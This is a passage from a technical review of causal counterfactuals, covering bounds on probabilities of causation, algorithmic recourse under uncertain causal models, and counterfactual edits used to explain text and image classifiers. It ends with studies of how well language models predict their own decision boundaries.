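The test was tried on data from 1,054 patients in an HIV trial that compared one drug with a combination of two. The outcomes were two kinds of immune cell count after 20 weeks, and the counts before treatment served as the extra measurement. Three standard versions of the assumed equations passed (p between 0.85 and 0.92). A version that mirrored one of the background factors, much as model B does, failed (p < 10⁻¹⁴⁰), so data can sometimes rule out extreme alternatives. The test could not choose among the three standard versions, though these mostly gave similar predictions. It also assumes that the earlier counts matter only through the patient's underlying immune state, so a version may fail because that assumption is wrong.

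### Bounds in place of a single value

An analyst can still draw some conclusions without these assumptions. Tian and Pearl define the *probability of sufficiency* as the chance that acting would have brought about a result, among people who neither acted nor got the result. For a refused applicant, it's the chance that the action would have led to approval.

Take the course again. Half of the people who take it are approved, against 16% of those who don't. How many of the refused 84% would the course have helped? If the 16% who are approved without it would all be approved with it too, then the other 34% must come from the refused group, which is 34/84, or about 41% of them. If the course would have cost every one of those 16% their approval, the whole 50% must come from the refused group, or about 59% of them. With a for the approval rate with the action and b for the rate without it, and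 no confounding, this is

max(0, a − b) / (1 − b) ≤ probability of sufficiency ≤ min(a, 1 − b) / (1 − b)

The true figure is 41% in model A and 59% in model B, the two ends of the range. If the course never prevents anyone from being approved, as Tian and Pearl's version of monotonicity assumes, the figure must be 41%.

That range is useful for refused applicants as a group. It is much less useful for the applicant with a score of 0.5, who would certainly succeed under one model and certainly fail under the other. Bounds become wider, and can become useless, as the question narrows to one person's exact result.

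When there is confounding, an experiment and records together constrain the probability of sufficiency, but neither constrains it at all alone. Tian and Pearl imagine a Mr B, who has survived an illness without taking a painkiller and wonders how risky it would be to start. In an experiment, 1.6% of patients given the drug die, compared with 1.4% of those not given it. In the records, which cover equal numbers of users and non-users, 0.2% of users and 2.8% of non-users die.

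If everyone took the drug, 1.6% of the population would die. Users who died already make up 0.1%, and users who survived would still survive, so the other 1.5% must be people who are now non-users. Non-users who died make up 1.4% of the population, and non-users who survived, like Mr B, make up 48.6%. If the drug would also have killed all the non-users who died, only 0.1% is left for the survivors, and Mr B's risk is 0.1/48.6, about 0.2%. If it would have saved them all, his risk is 1.5/48.6, about 3.1%. His risk is therefore between 0.2% and 3.1%, and assuming that the drug never prevents a death makes it 0.2%. The 1.6% from the experiment is the wrong figure for him because it ignores the fact that he survived without the drug.

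The same numbers give a definite answer for Mr A, who took the drug and died. If nobody had taken it, 1.4% of the population would have died, and the non-users who died account for all of that 1.4%. So no user would have died without the drug, and it must have killed Mr A. This individual counterfactual requires no assumption about the equations, as long as both studies describe the same population. Tian and Pearl designed the numbers to produce this result, and most cases will be more like Mr B's.

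They can also expose false claims of monotonicity. If an action never harms anyone, applying it to everyone cannot produce fewer successes than were recorded, and withholding it from everyone cannot produce more. Model B passes both checks even though the course harms some people in it, so this test, too, can refute monotonicity but not confirm it.

Later work makes the bounds narrower or more general. Kuroki and Cai (2012), in *Stratified Analysis of 'Probabilities of Causation'*, calculate them separately for people with different characteristics and then combine the results, which can narrow them without further assumptions. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) narrows them using whatever parts of the causal graph are known. While Tian and Pearl's bounds are for yes-or-no variables, Shu and Li (2026), in *Unified Sharp Bounds on Probabilities of Causation*,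 prove a single formula for actions and results with any finite number of values, and show that its bounds can't be narrowed without further assumptions.

### Changes that may not be well defined

All of this assumes that "had X been different" has a definite meaning. Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, doubt that it does when X is race or gender. One of their examples is "if Nora had not been Latina, she would not have been denied the loan". Evaluating this claim requires imagining the same Nora with a different race, which depends on what race is.

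Kasirzadeh and Smart consider three views of race. On the first, race is a biological trait that a person inherits. Only this view makes race something one could switch in a single person, and they reject it as scientifically outdated. On the second, there are no races, so there is nothing to switch. On the third, race is a social category that history and power have created, and which shapes how people live. They argue that, on this view, one cannot vary race apart from the social arrangements that give it its meaning.

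Kasirzadeh and Smart mainly criticize *counterfactual fairness*, a definition by Kusner and colleagues under which a decision is fair to someone if it would have been the same had they belonged to a different group. The definition holds only the background factors fixed and allows grades, say, to change along with race, so Kasirzadeh and Smart aren't quite right to read it as requiring everything else about the person to stay the same. But this hardly weakens their objection, because someone still has to specify how a different race would have changed Nora's grades, which requires a view of what race is.

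Kusner and colleagues had anticipated this objection, arguing that experimenters can intervene on one aspect of race, such as how others perceive it. Kasirzadeh and Smart answer that there is no agreed perception of race either. That is fair in general, but Kusner and colleagues' argument seems good enough for narrow questions. Changing the name on a job application is a definite action, and an experimenter can measure its effect on the number of interviews without a theory of race. The result doesn't show what effect a different upbringing would have had.

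Changing the race entry in a lender's record is just as definite. The objection doesn't apply to testing whether the model uses that entry, though it is a reason to write "if the record had listed a different ethnicity" instead of "if Nora had not been Latina".

A different reply is that causes need not be things anyone can manipulate. Bareinboim and colleagues say that their framework refers to manipulation without meaning to reduce causation to manipulation, and they cite work on fairness that deals with variables nobody can manipulate. On this view, do(X = x) is an operation on equations, and it is well defined whenever the equations are. I think this answers the charge of incoherence but does not solve the practical problem, because the equations still have to describe something. Kasirzadeh and Smart recommend that modellers first settle a list of questions, including which account of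 race they adopt and what they lose by turning race into a variable.

The problem also arises outside social categories, as with "had your salary been $85,000." Suppose the applicant can earn the extra $10,000 either through a raise or by moving to a city where rent is $3,000 higher. After the raise, they save another $3,000 and get the loan. After the move, they spend that $3,000 on rent, so their balance stays at $25,000 and the lender's sum is $85,000 + 5 × $25,000 = $210,000, which is too low. Both changes set the salary to $85,000, so do(salary = $85,000) alone doesn't determine whether the applicant gets the loan.

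This version of the problem is easy to fix by describing the move as an intervention on rent as well as salary. Structural causal models allow interventions on several variables at once, and also *soft* interventions, which change an equation without replacing it with a constant. Data can also show that "a higher salary" was too vague, if people who got raises and people who moved end up with different savings on the same salary and nothing else explains the difference. But this remedy doesn't determine how finely to divide actions. Two raises may also differ, if one comes with longer hours, and an analyst eventually has to decide that the remaining differences are too small to matter.

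## Causal advice when the causal model is only partly known

A lender can still give useful advice without settling every question about raises and savings, if it accepts that the advice will sometimes fail. Researchers have tried to do without different parts of the causal model. Some assume they know the graph but not the equations, while others don't assume they know the direction of every arrow. The most recent work also drops the assumption that only one action and its effects change an applicant between refusal and reapplication.

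### Unknown equations

*Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* assumes the analyst has the right causal graph and there is no hidden confounding. Even under these assumptions, no data can guarantee that an action with downstream effects will work, so the paper uses a safety margin instead of a guarantee.

A simpler method would fit one savings equation to the records and treat it as true. The method proposed here keeps every plausible equation. It assumes that the background factors are added to the rest of the equation and follow a normal distribution. It then uses a *Gaussian process*, a statistical technique that gives each smooth curve a probability according to how well it fits the records. Each curve implies its own background factors for the applicant and its own forecast of what an action would do, so the result is a range of forecasts. The search looks for the cheapest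 action that satisfies

average score − γ × standard deviation of the score ≥ 0.5

where 0.5 is the threshold for approval and γ controls how cautious the advice is.

Suppose the lender estimates that people save 30 cents of each extra dollar, with a standard deviation of 5 cents. A raise of δ then increases the lender's sum by 2.5δ on average, with a standard deviation of 5 × 0.05 × δ = 0.25δ. If γ is 2, the raise has to satisfy 2.5δ − 0.5δ ≥ $25,000. The applicant should therefore aim for a raise of $12,500, which is $2,500 more than they would need if the lender knew the savings equation exactly.

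### Averages among similar people

A fallback method assumes nothing about the form of the equations. It estimates what the action would do among people who share all the features that the action cannot affect. It first uses the records to estimate how each downstream feature varies among people with the same values of its direct causes, then applies these estimates in order down the graph, starting from the new value of the feature acted on. If the graph is right and nothing confounds the features, this gives the correct distribution of results for the group.

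For a raise, the relevant group is everyone with the new salary, so the method ignores this applicant's extra $2,500. The target salary is then $90,000, the same as when the extra savings did not last. Balances at a given salary have a standard deviation of $2,500, and adding a margin of two standard deviations raises the target to $100,000, which happens to be the salary in the original counterfactual explanation.

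*Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* tests these methods on simulated people, so the true equations can be used to check whether each action works. The table gives the success rate for 100 people, then the average effort as a percentage of the features' ranges.

| Simulated system | True equations | One linear fit | Many curves | Similar people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three features, linear | 100% (10.9) | 100% (11.0) | 100% (12.2) | 89% (12.1) |
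| Three features, curved | 100% (20.1) | 54% (20.6) | 100% (21.9) | 98% (26.0) |
| Three features, noise not additive | 100% (13.2) | 98% (14.0) | 95% (13.4) | 100% (13.6) |
| Loans, seven features | 100% (15.8) | 19% (15.4) | 100% (18.0) | 94% (23.7) |

In the loan simulation, advice from a single linear fit took about as much effort as ideal advice but usually fell short of approval. Advice based on many possible curves avoided this problem but took 14% more effort than ideal advice. Advice based on similar people took 50% more because it has to work for most of a group. The last row is for a lender that uses logistic regression. When the lender used a random forest, which combines many decision trees, advice from the single linear fit led to approval 94% of the time.

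The comparison is a little unfair to the single fit, because only the other two methods had a safety margin. Advice that aims exactly at the threshold fails whenever the forecast is slightly too optimistic. Testing a linear fit with a fixed margin would have shown how much of the improvement comes from modelling uncertainty and how much from aiming higher.

The paper also recommends the group method when background factors do not simply add to the rest of the equation. The evidence for this is weak. In that test, the group method succeeded for all 100 people, but the linear fit succeeded for 98, even though its assumptions were just as wrong. In a repeat with a coarser search, the success rates were 94% for the group method, 92% for the linear fit and 88% for the many-curves method.

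### Unknown arrows

Li, Sinnott and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Recourse under Causal Graph Ambiguity*, do not assume that the analyst has the right graph. They start from a *Markov equivalence class*, the set of all graphs that imply the same independences among the features. These graphs connect the same pairs of features but can differ in the direction of some arrows. For salary and balance there are two graphs, one with an arrow from salary to balance and one with the arrow reversed. The method assumes no hidden confounding, so the set excludes the possibility that family wealth explains both.

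For each graph, they fit equations with Gaussian processes and apply the test with the safety margin, using γ = 2. An action is *fully robust* if it passes under every candidate graph, and they search for the fully robust action that takes the least effort.

The loan example shows what this requires, even if the analyst knows the equations that go with each graph:

| | Raise needed | Deposit needed |
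|---|---|---|
| Salary affects balance | $10,000 | $5,000 |
| Balance affects salary | $25,000 | $3,080 |
| Enough in both cases | $25,000 | $5,000 |

The robust actions are the same as the two original counterfactual explanations. Side effects can only help in this example, so the worst graph for any action is the one in which that action has no side effects. Where side effects hurt, as when spending rises with income, the worst graph includes them, and an action chosen without accounting for them is not robust.

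In an example from Li and colleagues, one cannot tell from a mortgage applicant's records whether savings reduce debt or debt prevents saving. The action that takes the least effort under each causal graph fails under the other. Acting on both savings and debt at once works under either graph, because fixing both values removes the arrow between them.

Sometimes no robust action exists. Suppose a lender looks only at an applicant's balance, and the applicant can change only their salary. A raise could help if salary affects balance, but not if balance affects salary instead, so no action works under both graphs. The applicant has no robust action even if salary does affect balance and a modest raise would be enough.

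Robust actions become harder to find as the number of candidate graphs grows. Li and colleagues built a system of 20 features with 20 candidate graphs and gave 100 simulated people a single feature to act on. With 15 of the graphs in the set, everyone had a robust action. With 18, only 38 people did, and with all 20, nobody did. They chose the lender's model and the order of the graphs to produce this decline, so the example shows only that such a decline can happen.

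They therefore also tried a weaker requirement, in which each graph gets a weight and an action only has to pass under graphs that make up a chosen share of the total weight. In the 20-graph example with equal weights, 95 people had an action that met an 80% requirement.

### What robustness costs

The main tests compare both versions with advice based on one graph picked at random. Each cell in the table gives the number of people out of 1,000 who received advice, and then the number who would have succeeded by acting on it. The weaker requirement was 80% of the weight in the first two rows and 50% in the loan rows.

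| Simulated system | One random graph | Every graph | Chosen share of graphs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three features, 6 graphs | 945, 557 | 906, 896 | 925, 882 |
| Chain of 20 features, 20 graphs | 433, 181 | 341, 251 | 436, 184 |
| Loans, 4 graphs | 946, 912 | 937, 925 | 937, 909 |
| Loans, 8 graphs, no deposits allowed | 143, 121 | 19, 17 | 202, 186 |

With three features, full robustness reduced the failure rate from 41% to 1% and took only roughly 12% more effort among people who received advice both ways. On the 20-feature chains, it took nearly 30% more effort, and about a quarter of the advice still failed. In the last row, full robustness left almost everyone without advice, including many people whom the weaker requirement helped.

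In the 20-feature chains, more people received advice under the 80% requirement than under full robustness, but fewer succeeded. The 80% requirement lets an action fail under four of the 20 graphs, and the true graph can be one of them. Results varied so much among the ten simulated systems that nearly all of this advice must have worked in some and almost none in others. All 436 actions passed a second check against the fitted models, but only 184 worked.

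When Li and colleagues retested the 341 fully robust actions for the 20-feature chains with new random samples, only 229 still passed under every graph. The search favours actions that passed by luck, because it tries many actions, tests each one with a limited number of samples and keeps the least demanding one that passes. "Robust" here means that an action passed a noisy test, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that the test provides no calibrated statistical guarantee.

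Weights based on a mistaken belief can do more harm than equal weights. In a separate test with 500 people and an 80% requirement, equal weights led to advice for 205 people, of whom 162 succeeded. Li and colleagues then gave 80% of the weight to one wrong graph that exaggerated the effects of easy actions, so an action had to work only under that graph. This led to advice for 258 people, of whom only 38 succeeded. They built this case to mislead the method, and a real expert's mistake might do less damage. But a lender that judged its advice by how many people received it would have preferred the wrong weights. Li and colleagues suggest that any recommendation should state which graphs it fails under, and lenders should probably do at least that.

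All of this depends on the true graph being in the set. Li and colleagues supplied the set themselves, whereas a lender would have to infer it from data and could easily leave out the true graph. The number of candidate graphs can also grow exponentially with the number of undecided arrows.

### People who change between attempts

The tests so far assume that a person's background factors stay the same until they reapply. Plečko and colleagues examine this assumption with the student who retakes an exam after two weeks. The score is

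score := office hours + 2 × ability − stress + sleep

where "office hours" is 1 for students who went to the teaching assistants for help and 0 for the rest. Ability, stress and sleep each vary around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and the pass mark is 1.

A student who skipped office hours scores 0 and fails. She attends them before the second exam. Her ability is the same, but her stress and sleep are new draws from the same distributions.

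The three background factors together give scores a variance of 4 + 1 + 1 = 6, and ability accounts for 4 of it, so we should expect two-thirds of a student's distance from the average to carry over to the second exam. Given the first score, the variance of the second is 6 − 4²/6 = 10/3. This student was exactly average for people who skip office hours, so if she goes to office hours before the second exam, her expected score is 1 and her chance of passing is 1/2. If she had retaken the exam without going, her chance would have been about 29%.

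The answer depends on how much we assume carries over, especially for someone who did badly the first time:

| What carries over to the second exam | Chance of passing after a first score of 0 | Chance of passing after a first score of −3 |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 100% | 0% |
| Ability only | 50% | 14% |
| Nothing | 50% | 50% |

The first row shows the structural counterfactual, which adds one point to the old score. In this counterfactual, the first student is certain to pass, but with no margin.

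Someone who could see the student's background factors would be more optimistic. Suppose her ability was 1 and she failed because her stress was 1 and her sleep −1. Her second score would average 1 + 2 × 1 = 3, with a variance of 2 from the new stress and sleep, so her chance of passing would be about 0.92. Plečko and colleagues give 0.76 because one line of their calculation leaves out the 2 in front of ability. An adviser who sees only the old score can only put her chance at 1/2, because many other combinations of ability, stress and sleep would also have produced a 0.

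### Post-recourse stability

Plečko and colleagues need a condition they call *post-recourse stability* to forecast second attempts from ordinary records. For features downstream of the action, lasting traits must persist and temporary ones must come from the same distribution as before, as the exam example assumes. Features that the action does not affect must keep all their background factors.

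Under this condition, if everyone takes part, the second scores of students who go to office hours have the same distribution as the first scores of students who had already gone, which the university already has. If students were instead one standard deviation more stressed before a retake and slept one standard deviation less, the average second score would be −1 instead of 1, and the university could not tell this from the old records.

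It seems natural to require that unaffected features keep their background factors when an exam is two weeks away, but doubtful when a loan application is two years away. *Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse* (De Toni, Teso and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when the world changes in the meantime. Suppose our applicant gets the $10,000 raise, but higher rents mean that people now save only 28% of their salary. The balance is then $26,300, the lender's sum is $216,500, and the lender refuses again.

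In their simulations, individual and group advice both failed more often as the trend grew stronger, even when the methods allowed for errors in the person's record. They propose a group method that forecasts what the features will be when the action takes effect. The method works only as well as the forecast, which they assume someone can supply. Only actions that fix every feature are unaffected by drift, because nothing then depends on the past, but few people could carry out such an action.

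### Connecting the first attempt with the second

Even with stability, the old records do not show how a person's first result is related to their second. Plečko and colleagues describe this relation by rank. For example, the applicant's balance of $25,000 is at about the 84th percentile for people who earn $75,000. A *copula* is a function that specifies how likely each new percentile is, given the old one. The paper uses Frank's copula, a standard one with a single parameter τ. At τ = 1 everyone keeps their rank, at τ = 0 the old rank is irrelevant, and negative values tend to reverse the order.

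This connects the earlier methods, because the forecast equals the individual counterfactual at τ = 1 and the estimate for similar people at τ = 0. *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* had already suggested giving individual advice when background factors mostly describe the person, and group advice when they mostly describe the person's changing circumstances. The copula also allows for the cases in between, which are probably the most common.

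Ordinary records contain no information about τ, so an analyst has to try several values and see how much the forecast changes. Plečko and colleagues did this with the records of 10,459 applicants for home-equity credit. They chose refused applicants who had fallen behind on more than 30% of their accounts and were using over half of their credit limit. The simulated action raised the share of accounts on which they had never fallen behind to 85% and cut credit use to 20% of the limit. As τ fell from 1 to 0.7, the forecasts for each person became more spread out, as expected.

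Nobody took this action, and it is hard to see how anyone could. A missed payment stays on the record, so someone with six clean accounts out of ten would need 17 new clean accounts to reach 85%. That would greatly increase the number of accounts, which is another feature in the model. But in the assumed graph, the number of accounts is a cause of the share that are clean, so changing the share leaves the number unchanged.

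### Learning from people who acted

If an institution records what happens after it gives advice, it will have records from before and after the action for everyone who acts and reapplies.

If stability holds, a modest number of pairs is enough to estimate τ. The analyst uses the large set of ordinary records to convert each person's old and new values into percentiles, then finds the τ that best fits the pairs. Only refused people reapply, so their first percentiles are not typical, but the analyst accounts for this by taking those percentiles as given. Unrecorded differences between people who follow the advice and people who don't can still bias the estimate. For example, if the more motivated applicants act, and motivation also helps them save, the estimate will be too optimistic for everyone else.

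The pairs can also show that the copula is wrong. Plečko and colleagues simulated credit applicants in two ways, with 5,000 ordinary records and 500 pairs in each of 100 runs. When the data followed Frank's copula with τ = 2/3, their test raised false alarms about as often as it should. When everyone's rank rose on the second attempt, which also violates stability, the test usually detected the problem. This is encouraging, but a rise in everyone's rank is easy to detect. The wrong type of copula, instability and hidden confounding can all lead to a rejection, and the rejection does not identify which of them is responsible.

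With enough pairs, the analyst can drop both the copula and the stability condition, and predict a person's new value directly from the old value, its old causes and its new causes. For linear models, Plečko and colleagues prove that using the old record reduces the variance of the prediction error from σ² to about (1 − ρ²)σ², where ρ is the correlation between the old and new background factors. In the exam, ρ is 2/3, so the variance falls from 6 to 10/3.

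They tested this on 50 simulated applicants whose ranks always rose. Forecasts that used the old record were more accurate than those that ignored it, and the copula did worst because its assumptions were false. But this method had pairs for every refused applicant in a sample of 10,000. It also learns only about actions that many people have already taken, so it cannot help the first people to receive a new piece of advice.

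### How failure would show

| What the analyst does not know | What they still have to know | What the method offers | A sign that it has failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The equations | The graph, and that there is no hidden confounding; for individual advice, also that background factors add | A forecast score above the threshold by a chosen margin | Downstream features change by more or less than the forecast |
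| Some arrows | A set of graphs that includes the true one, and that there is no hidden confounding | The same margin under every graph, or under a chosen share of them | A downstream feature does not respond to the action in the way any candidate graph implies |
| How people change | The graph, that there is no hidden confounding, and either stability with a value for τ or many before-and-after pairs | A probability of success for people with the same record | The pairs fail the copula test, or people who did not act have changed too |

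Only the before-and-after data include a check on whether the advice works. The other methods can look successful until someone follows up the people who used them. As the 436 actions that passed their check show, passing a test inside the model may be weak evidence that advice will work. A lender could find out fairly quickly by tracking the applicants who return. If 95% of them should succeed, the chance of the lender refusing eight or more of the first 50 is less than one in a hundred, so eight refusals would be strong evidence that the true success rate is lower.

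The lender should also keep the records of people who reapply without following the advice. In the exam example, a student whose first score was 0 has about a 29% chance of passing a retake with no extra help, so counting every pass as a success for office hours would overstate how much they help. If the people who didn't follow the advice have become much better or worse off since their first application, the problem is more likely to be drift than a wrong arrow in the causal graph.

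## Counterfactuals for text and images

Testing a lender's model with a different balance is easy because the balance is a single entry in a record. A model for restaurant reviews or brain scans takes words or pixels as input, and a property such as "the food was bad" or "the patient is old", which researchers call a *concept*, is spread over many of them. To find out how much a concept affects the model's output, someone has to edit the text or image so that the concept is different, and this edit stands in for the intervention.

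Anyone can run the model on the edited text and see the new prediction, just as with a changed loan record. The edit itself is uncertain, because nobody knows exactly what the reviewer would have written if the food had been bad.

### One review with worse food

Abraham, D'Oosterlink and colleagues (2022), in *CEBaB*, illustrate their collection of edited restaurant reviews with a short invented one about a lobster dinner. Suppose someone asks for a version of it with bad food, and a rating model scores two possible results as follows:

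| Review | Predicted stars |
|---|---|
| Excellent lobster and decor, and friendly waiter. | 5 |
| Terrible lobster, excellent decor, and friendly waiter. | 3 |
| Terrible lobster, excellent decor, and a waiter who ignored us. | 2 |

Making the food bad lowers the rating by two stars in the first edit and by three in the second. One of those three stars is lost because the second edit also changed the description of the waiter, which was not requested.

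Whether the second edit is a mistake depends on why bad food and bad service go together. If a diner complains about a terrible lobster and the waiter turns cold, the worse service is part of the food's effect, just as extra savings are part of a raise's effect. If badly run restaurants tend to hire both poor cooks and rude waiters, the edited review should keep the waiter friendly, because changing the lobster does not change the management. An editor who has read many reviews may write the two complaints together in either case.

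### The effect of a concept on a prediction

Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, defined the quantity that such edits are meant to measure. For a concept C that an image I either has (1) or lacks (0), the causal effect on a model f is the difference between two averages:

E[f(I) | do(C = 1)] − E[f(I) | do(C = 0)]

Without the do-operators, this becomes the difference between the model's average predictions for images that happen to have the concept and images that happen to lack it:

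E[f(I) | C = 1] − E[f(I) | C = 0]

To compare the two, Goyal and colleagues drew pictures of single bars and trained models to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones. The bars were red or green, and the strength of the correlation between colour and direction varied across datasets. Because the researchers had drawn the bars, they could recolour each one without changing anything else.

| Horizontal bars that were red | Vertical bars that were red | Causal effect of colour | Difference between red and green images |
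|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 0.00 | 0.21 |
| 99% | 50% | 0.39 | 0.69 |
| 98% | 2% | 0.47 | 0.97 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.58 | 1.00 |

In the first row the model ignores colour. But 60% of red bars are horizontal, compared with 40% of green ones, so even a model that uses only direction will answer "horizontal" about 20 percentage points more often for red bars. The last column therefore overstates how much the model uses colour in every row.

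Nobody can recolour the world behind an ordinary photograph so neatly. Goyal and colleagues therefore trained a generative model to produce pairs of images that differ in one concept. When it invented both images of a pair, it estimated the effect in the last row at 0.59, almost exactly right. When it started from an existing image and regenerated that image with the other colour, the estimate was only 0.30. The second procedure is the one needed to explain a single decision. (On coloured digits, both came close to the true value.)

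Their definition also assumes that one concept can change while all the others stay the same, so it doesn't cover cases where one concept affects another, such as when a complaint about the lobster makes a waiter unfriendly.

### Reviews that people edited

CEBaB applied the same idea to text, with people doing the editing. Abraham and colleagues took 2,299 reviews from the booking site OpenTable and asked crowdworkers to change what each said about food, service, ambiance or noise while keeping everything else the same. The resulting dataset has 15,089 texts, including the originals. Five workers then labelled each text's opinion of each aspect, and five gave it an overall star rating. In 99% of the edits, the majority label matched the one the editor was aiming for.

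Changing the food from bad to good raised the workers' ratings by 1.84 stars on average, compared with 0.98 for service and 0.72 for noise. The same changes raised the ratings predicted by BERT, a language model that Abraham and colleagues had trained for this task, by 1.90, 1.42 and 0.75 stars. BERT had learned roughly the right order but gave service too much weight.

They then tested whether explanation methods could predict how the model's output would change from each review to its edited version. The simple baseline was to look up a different review with the desired combination of opinions and use the model's prediction for it. The table gives each method's error when the model is BERT, so lower is better.

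| Method | Error in direction | Error in size |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline: look up a similar review | 0.61 | 0.44 |
| S-Learner: regression on the four opinions | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| INLP: erase the concept inside the model | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| CausaLM: retrain the model to ignore the concept | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| TCAV: follow a "concept direction" inside the model | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| ConceptSHAP: Shapley values for concepts | 1.11 | 0.56 |
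| Random guess | 1.00 | 0.67 |

Several well-known methods did poorly, but the comparison was uneven. The baseline and the regression had information about whether the food was getting better or worse, while the four methods ranked just above the random guess did not.

The edits were also an unreliable standard. In 176 cases, two edits of the same review had the same goal. The resulting ratings mostly differed by no more than one star, but one star is about the average effect of good service. Some edits also changed much more than their goal required. One worker, who had to add a complaint about noise, replaced a remark that the place was a "HOTEL restaurant" with one that it was "extremely loud", which also removed the mention of the hotel. In two other edits, the writer "hated" and "loved" an afternoon at the same restaurant. In the dataset, the second counts as expressing no opinion on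 ambiance, so the pair implies that removing a complaint about ambiance raises the rating by four stars.

Language models can now do this editing cheaply, but they also make unrequested changes. *RATE* (2024), which studies the models that score a language model's answers during training, addresses this by rewriting each text twice. For example, it rewrites a positive text as negative, rewrites the result as positive again, and compares the two rewrites. This cancels out changes that the rewriter makes in both directions, such as tidying the grammar, but not changes it makes in only one, such as adding a rude waiter whenever it turns a restaurant review negative.

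*Compared to What?* (2026) adds a control group of reworded prompts. Suppose swapping a patient's gender in a prompt changes 8% of a model's answers. If rewording the prompt without changing its meaning also changes 8%, the swap is no evidence that the model responds to gender.

### Counterfactual texts from known equations

A human edit shows what the editor thinks the counterfactual text would look like. Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) wanted the text that a causal model implies, so in *LIBERTy* they invented the causal model first. They built three datasets: nurse interviews for predicting workplace violence, medical forum posts for predicting a disease, and job applicants' personal statements for predicting how well qualified they are.

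In each dataset, equations determine the concepts, and the language model GPT-4o then writes a text that expresses them, using a template and a few facts about an invented author, which act as background factors. GPT-4o always picks its most likely next word, so the process has no unrecorded randomness. To make a counterfactual, Toker and colleagues apply Pearl's three steps to these equations, using the recorded background factors, and have GPT-4o write the text again.

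One of their examples is James, an African American nurse in a psychiatric department. With gender coded 1 for men and 0 for women, and race coded 0 for African Americans, the equation for department is

department := 0.5 × gender + 0.4 × race + 0.4 + background factor

rounded to a whole number from 0 to 3, where 1 is intensive care and 2 is psychiatry. If James's background factor is 0.8, the sum is 1.7, which rounds to psychiatry. For a woman with the same background factor it is 1.2, which rounds to intensive care. The counterfactual interview is therefore with a woman who works in intensive care. An editor who changed only the name and the pronouns would have left her in psychiatry.

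The equation doesn't have to be true of real nurses, because the benchmark only tests whether an explanation predicts how a model will respond to the new text. Toker and colleagues tested eight explanation methods on five models. The table shows the methods' average errors and how often they correctly ranked two changes by their effect on the prediction. Guessing would give the correct ranking about 50% of the time.

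| Method | Error | Correct order |
|---|---|---|
| Look up texts that a model trained on the task treats as similar | 0.34 | 74% |
| Look up texts with similar concepts | 0.44 | 69% |
| Look up texts with similar general meaning | 0.49 | 65% |
| Have a language model edit the text | 0.55 | 49% |
| Erase the concept inside the model (disease data only) | 0.65 | 46% |

Edits by language models had done best in earlier work on CEBaB, but here they were no better than guessing at the order. Toker and colleagues explain that CEBaB rewarded edits that resembled human ones, which language models imitate well.

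I think the result is slightly weaker evidence against editing than it seems. The editor was a different language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, which wasn't given the equations and could hardly have inferred that gender moves nurses between departments by 0.5. The looked-up texts came from the same equations and writer as the correct answers. The comparison shows that fluent editing can't replace a causal model, but an editor given the equations might do much better.

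Instructions about causal roles helped a little. In a smaller test on the personal statements, Gemini's edits gave the correct order 49% of the time when the prompt named only the concept to change, and 54% when it also told Gemini to hold the causes of that concept fixed and let its effects vary, which is the right instruction in theory. Telling Gemini to keep everything else the same did better, at 58%, although Toker and colleagues describe the causal prompt as the best of four when reporting their results.

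They also suggest that GPT-4o reacts little to race, gender and age because its developers trained it to avoid bias. The evidence is mixed. GPT-4o also reacted less to symptoms such as headache than the models trained on this data did, and in the nurse interviews it reacted to race more than any other model did.

Thirteen human judges found 94% of the intended concept values in the texts, but only 85% in the personal statements, so some texts did not fully reflect the interventions.

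### Counterfactuals that models give for themselves

A person can also ask a language model what would have changed its answer. The reply is a claim about the model, so the person can easily check it by giving the model the changed input in a new conversation that doesn't include its first answer.

Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, did this with seven models and three tasks, such as predicting from a house's size and rooms whether it costs more than $1.5 million. Each task had fewer than 2,000 possible inputs. They ran every input through each model, so they knew the nearest input that would have changed each answer.

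When asked for a counterfactual, the models nearly always gave one that worked, though it changed the input much more than necessary. The counterfactuals from OpenAI's o3 always worked but overshot the nearest one by 16% to 50% of the greatest distance in the dataset. Asked what would make a house expensive enough, o3 gave the largest house available 46% of the time. When asked for the smallest change, the models usually changed too little. On the income task, the share of counterfactuals that worked fell from 97% to 36% on average. Even when asked for the smallest change, the models found a nearest counterfactual only 15% of the time across the three tasks.

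o3 scored 100% on a separate test of comparing distances, so arithmetic was not the main obstacle. Mayne and colleagues read 30 reasoning transcripts from DeepSeek-R1 70B and found no attempts to predict its own answer. The transcripts read as if they were explaining a different model. Telling DeepSeek-R1 70B to predict its own answer raised its success rate only from 21% to 23%.

Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, reached a more hopeful conclusion. They asked ten open models to edit film reviews and short statements so that the model's own classification of the text would change. The success rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. On film reviews, the smallest Llama model succeeded 4% of the time and the largest 89%.

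The two findings are compatible because the second task requires much less self-knowledge. Replacing "dull" with "engaging" in a film review will change almost any competent model's answer, so a model can produce that edit without any knowledge of itself. A useful comparison would measure how often one model's edits change another model's answer. Neither study included a model released in 2026, so current models may do better on both tasks.

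Kalyvas and colleagues also had the models name the decisive words before editing them. The edits then overlapped more with the words that people marked as important, but the success rate rose in 11 of 20 settings and fell in nine compared with the plain prompt. It fell every time for Qwen models with 14 billion parameters or more. An explanation can therefore seem more sensible to a reader even though it describes the model less well.

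A similar check applies to explanations in ordinary prose. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) calls them faithful if the concepts they mention most are the ones that change the model's answers.

Training may help models predict how changes to a prompt would affect their answers. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trains two models on the results of real prompt edits, then gives them questions containing a hint and asks whether their answers would change without it. Both models became substantially better at this, although their training had not included hints. However, a model could memorise facts about its old behaviour, which the training itself may alter. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) tests for this by checking whether a trained model's explanations fit its behaviour before or after training, and reports that the explanations change along with the behaviour.

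### Generating a causal counterfactual image

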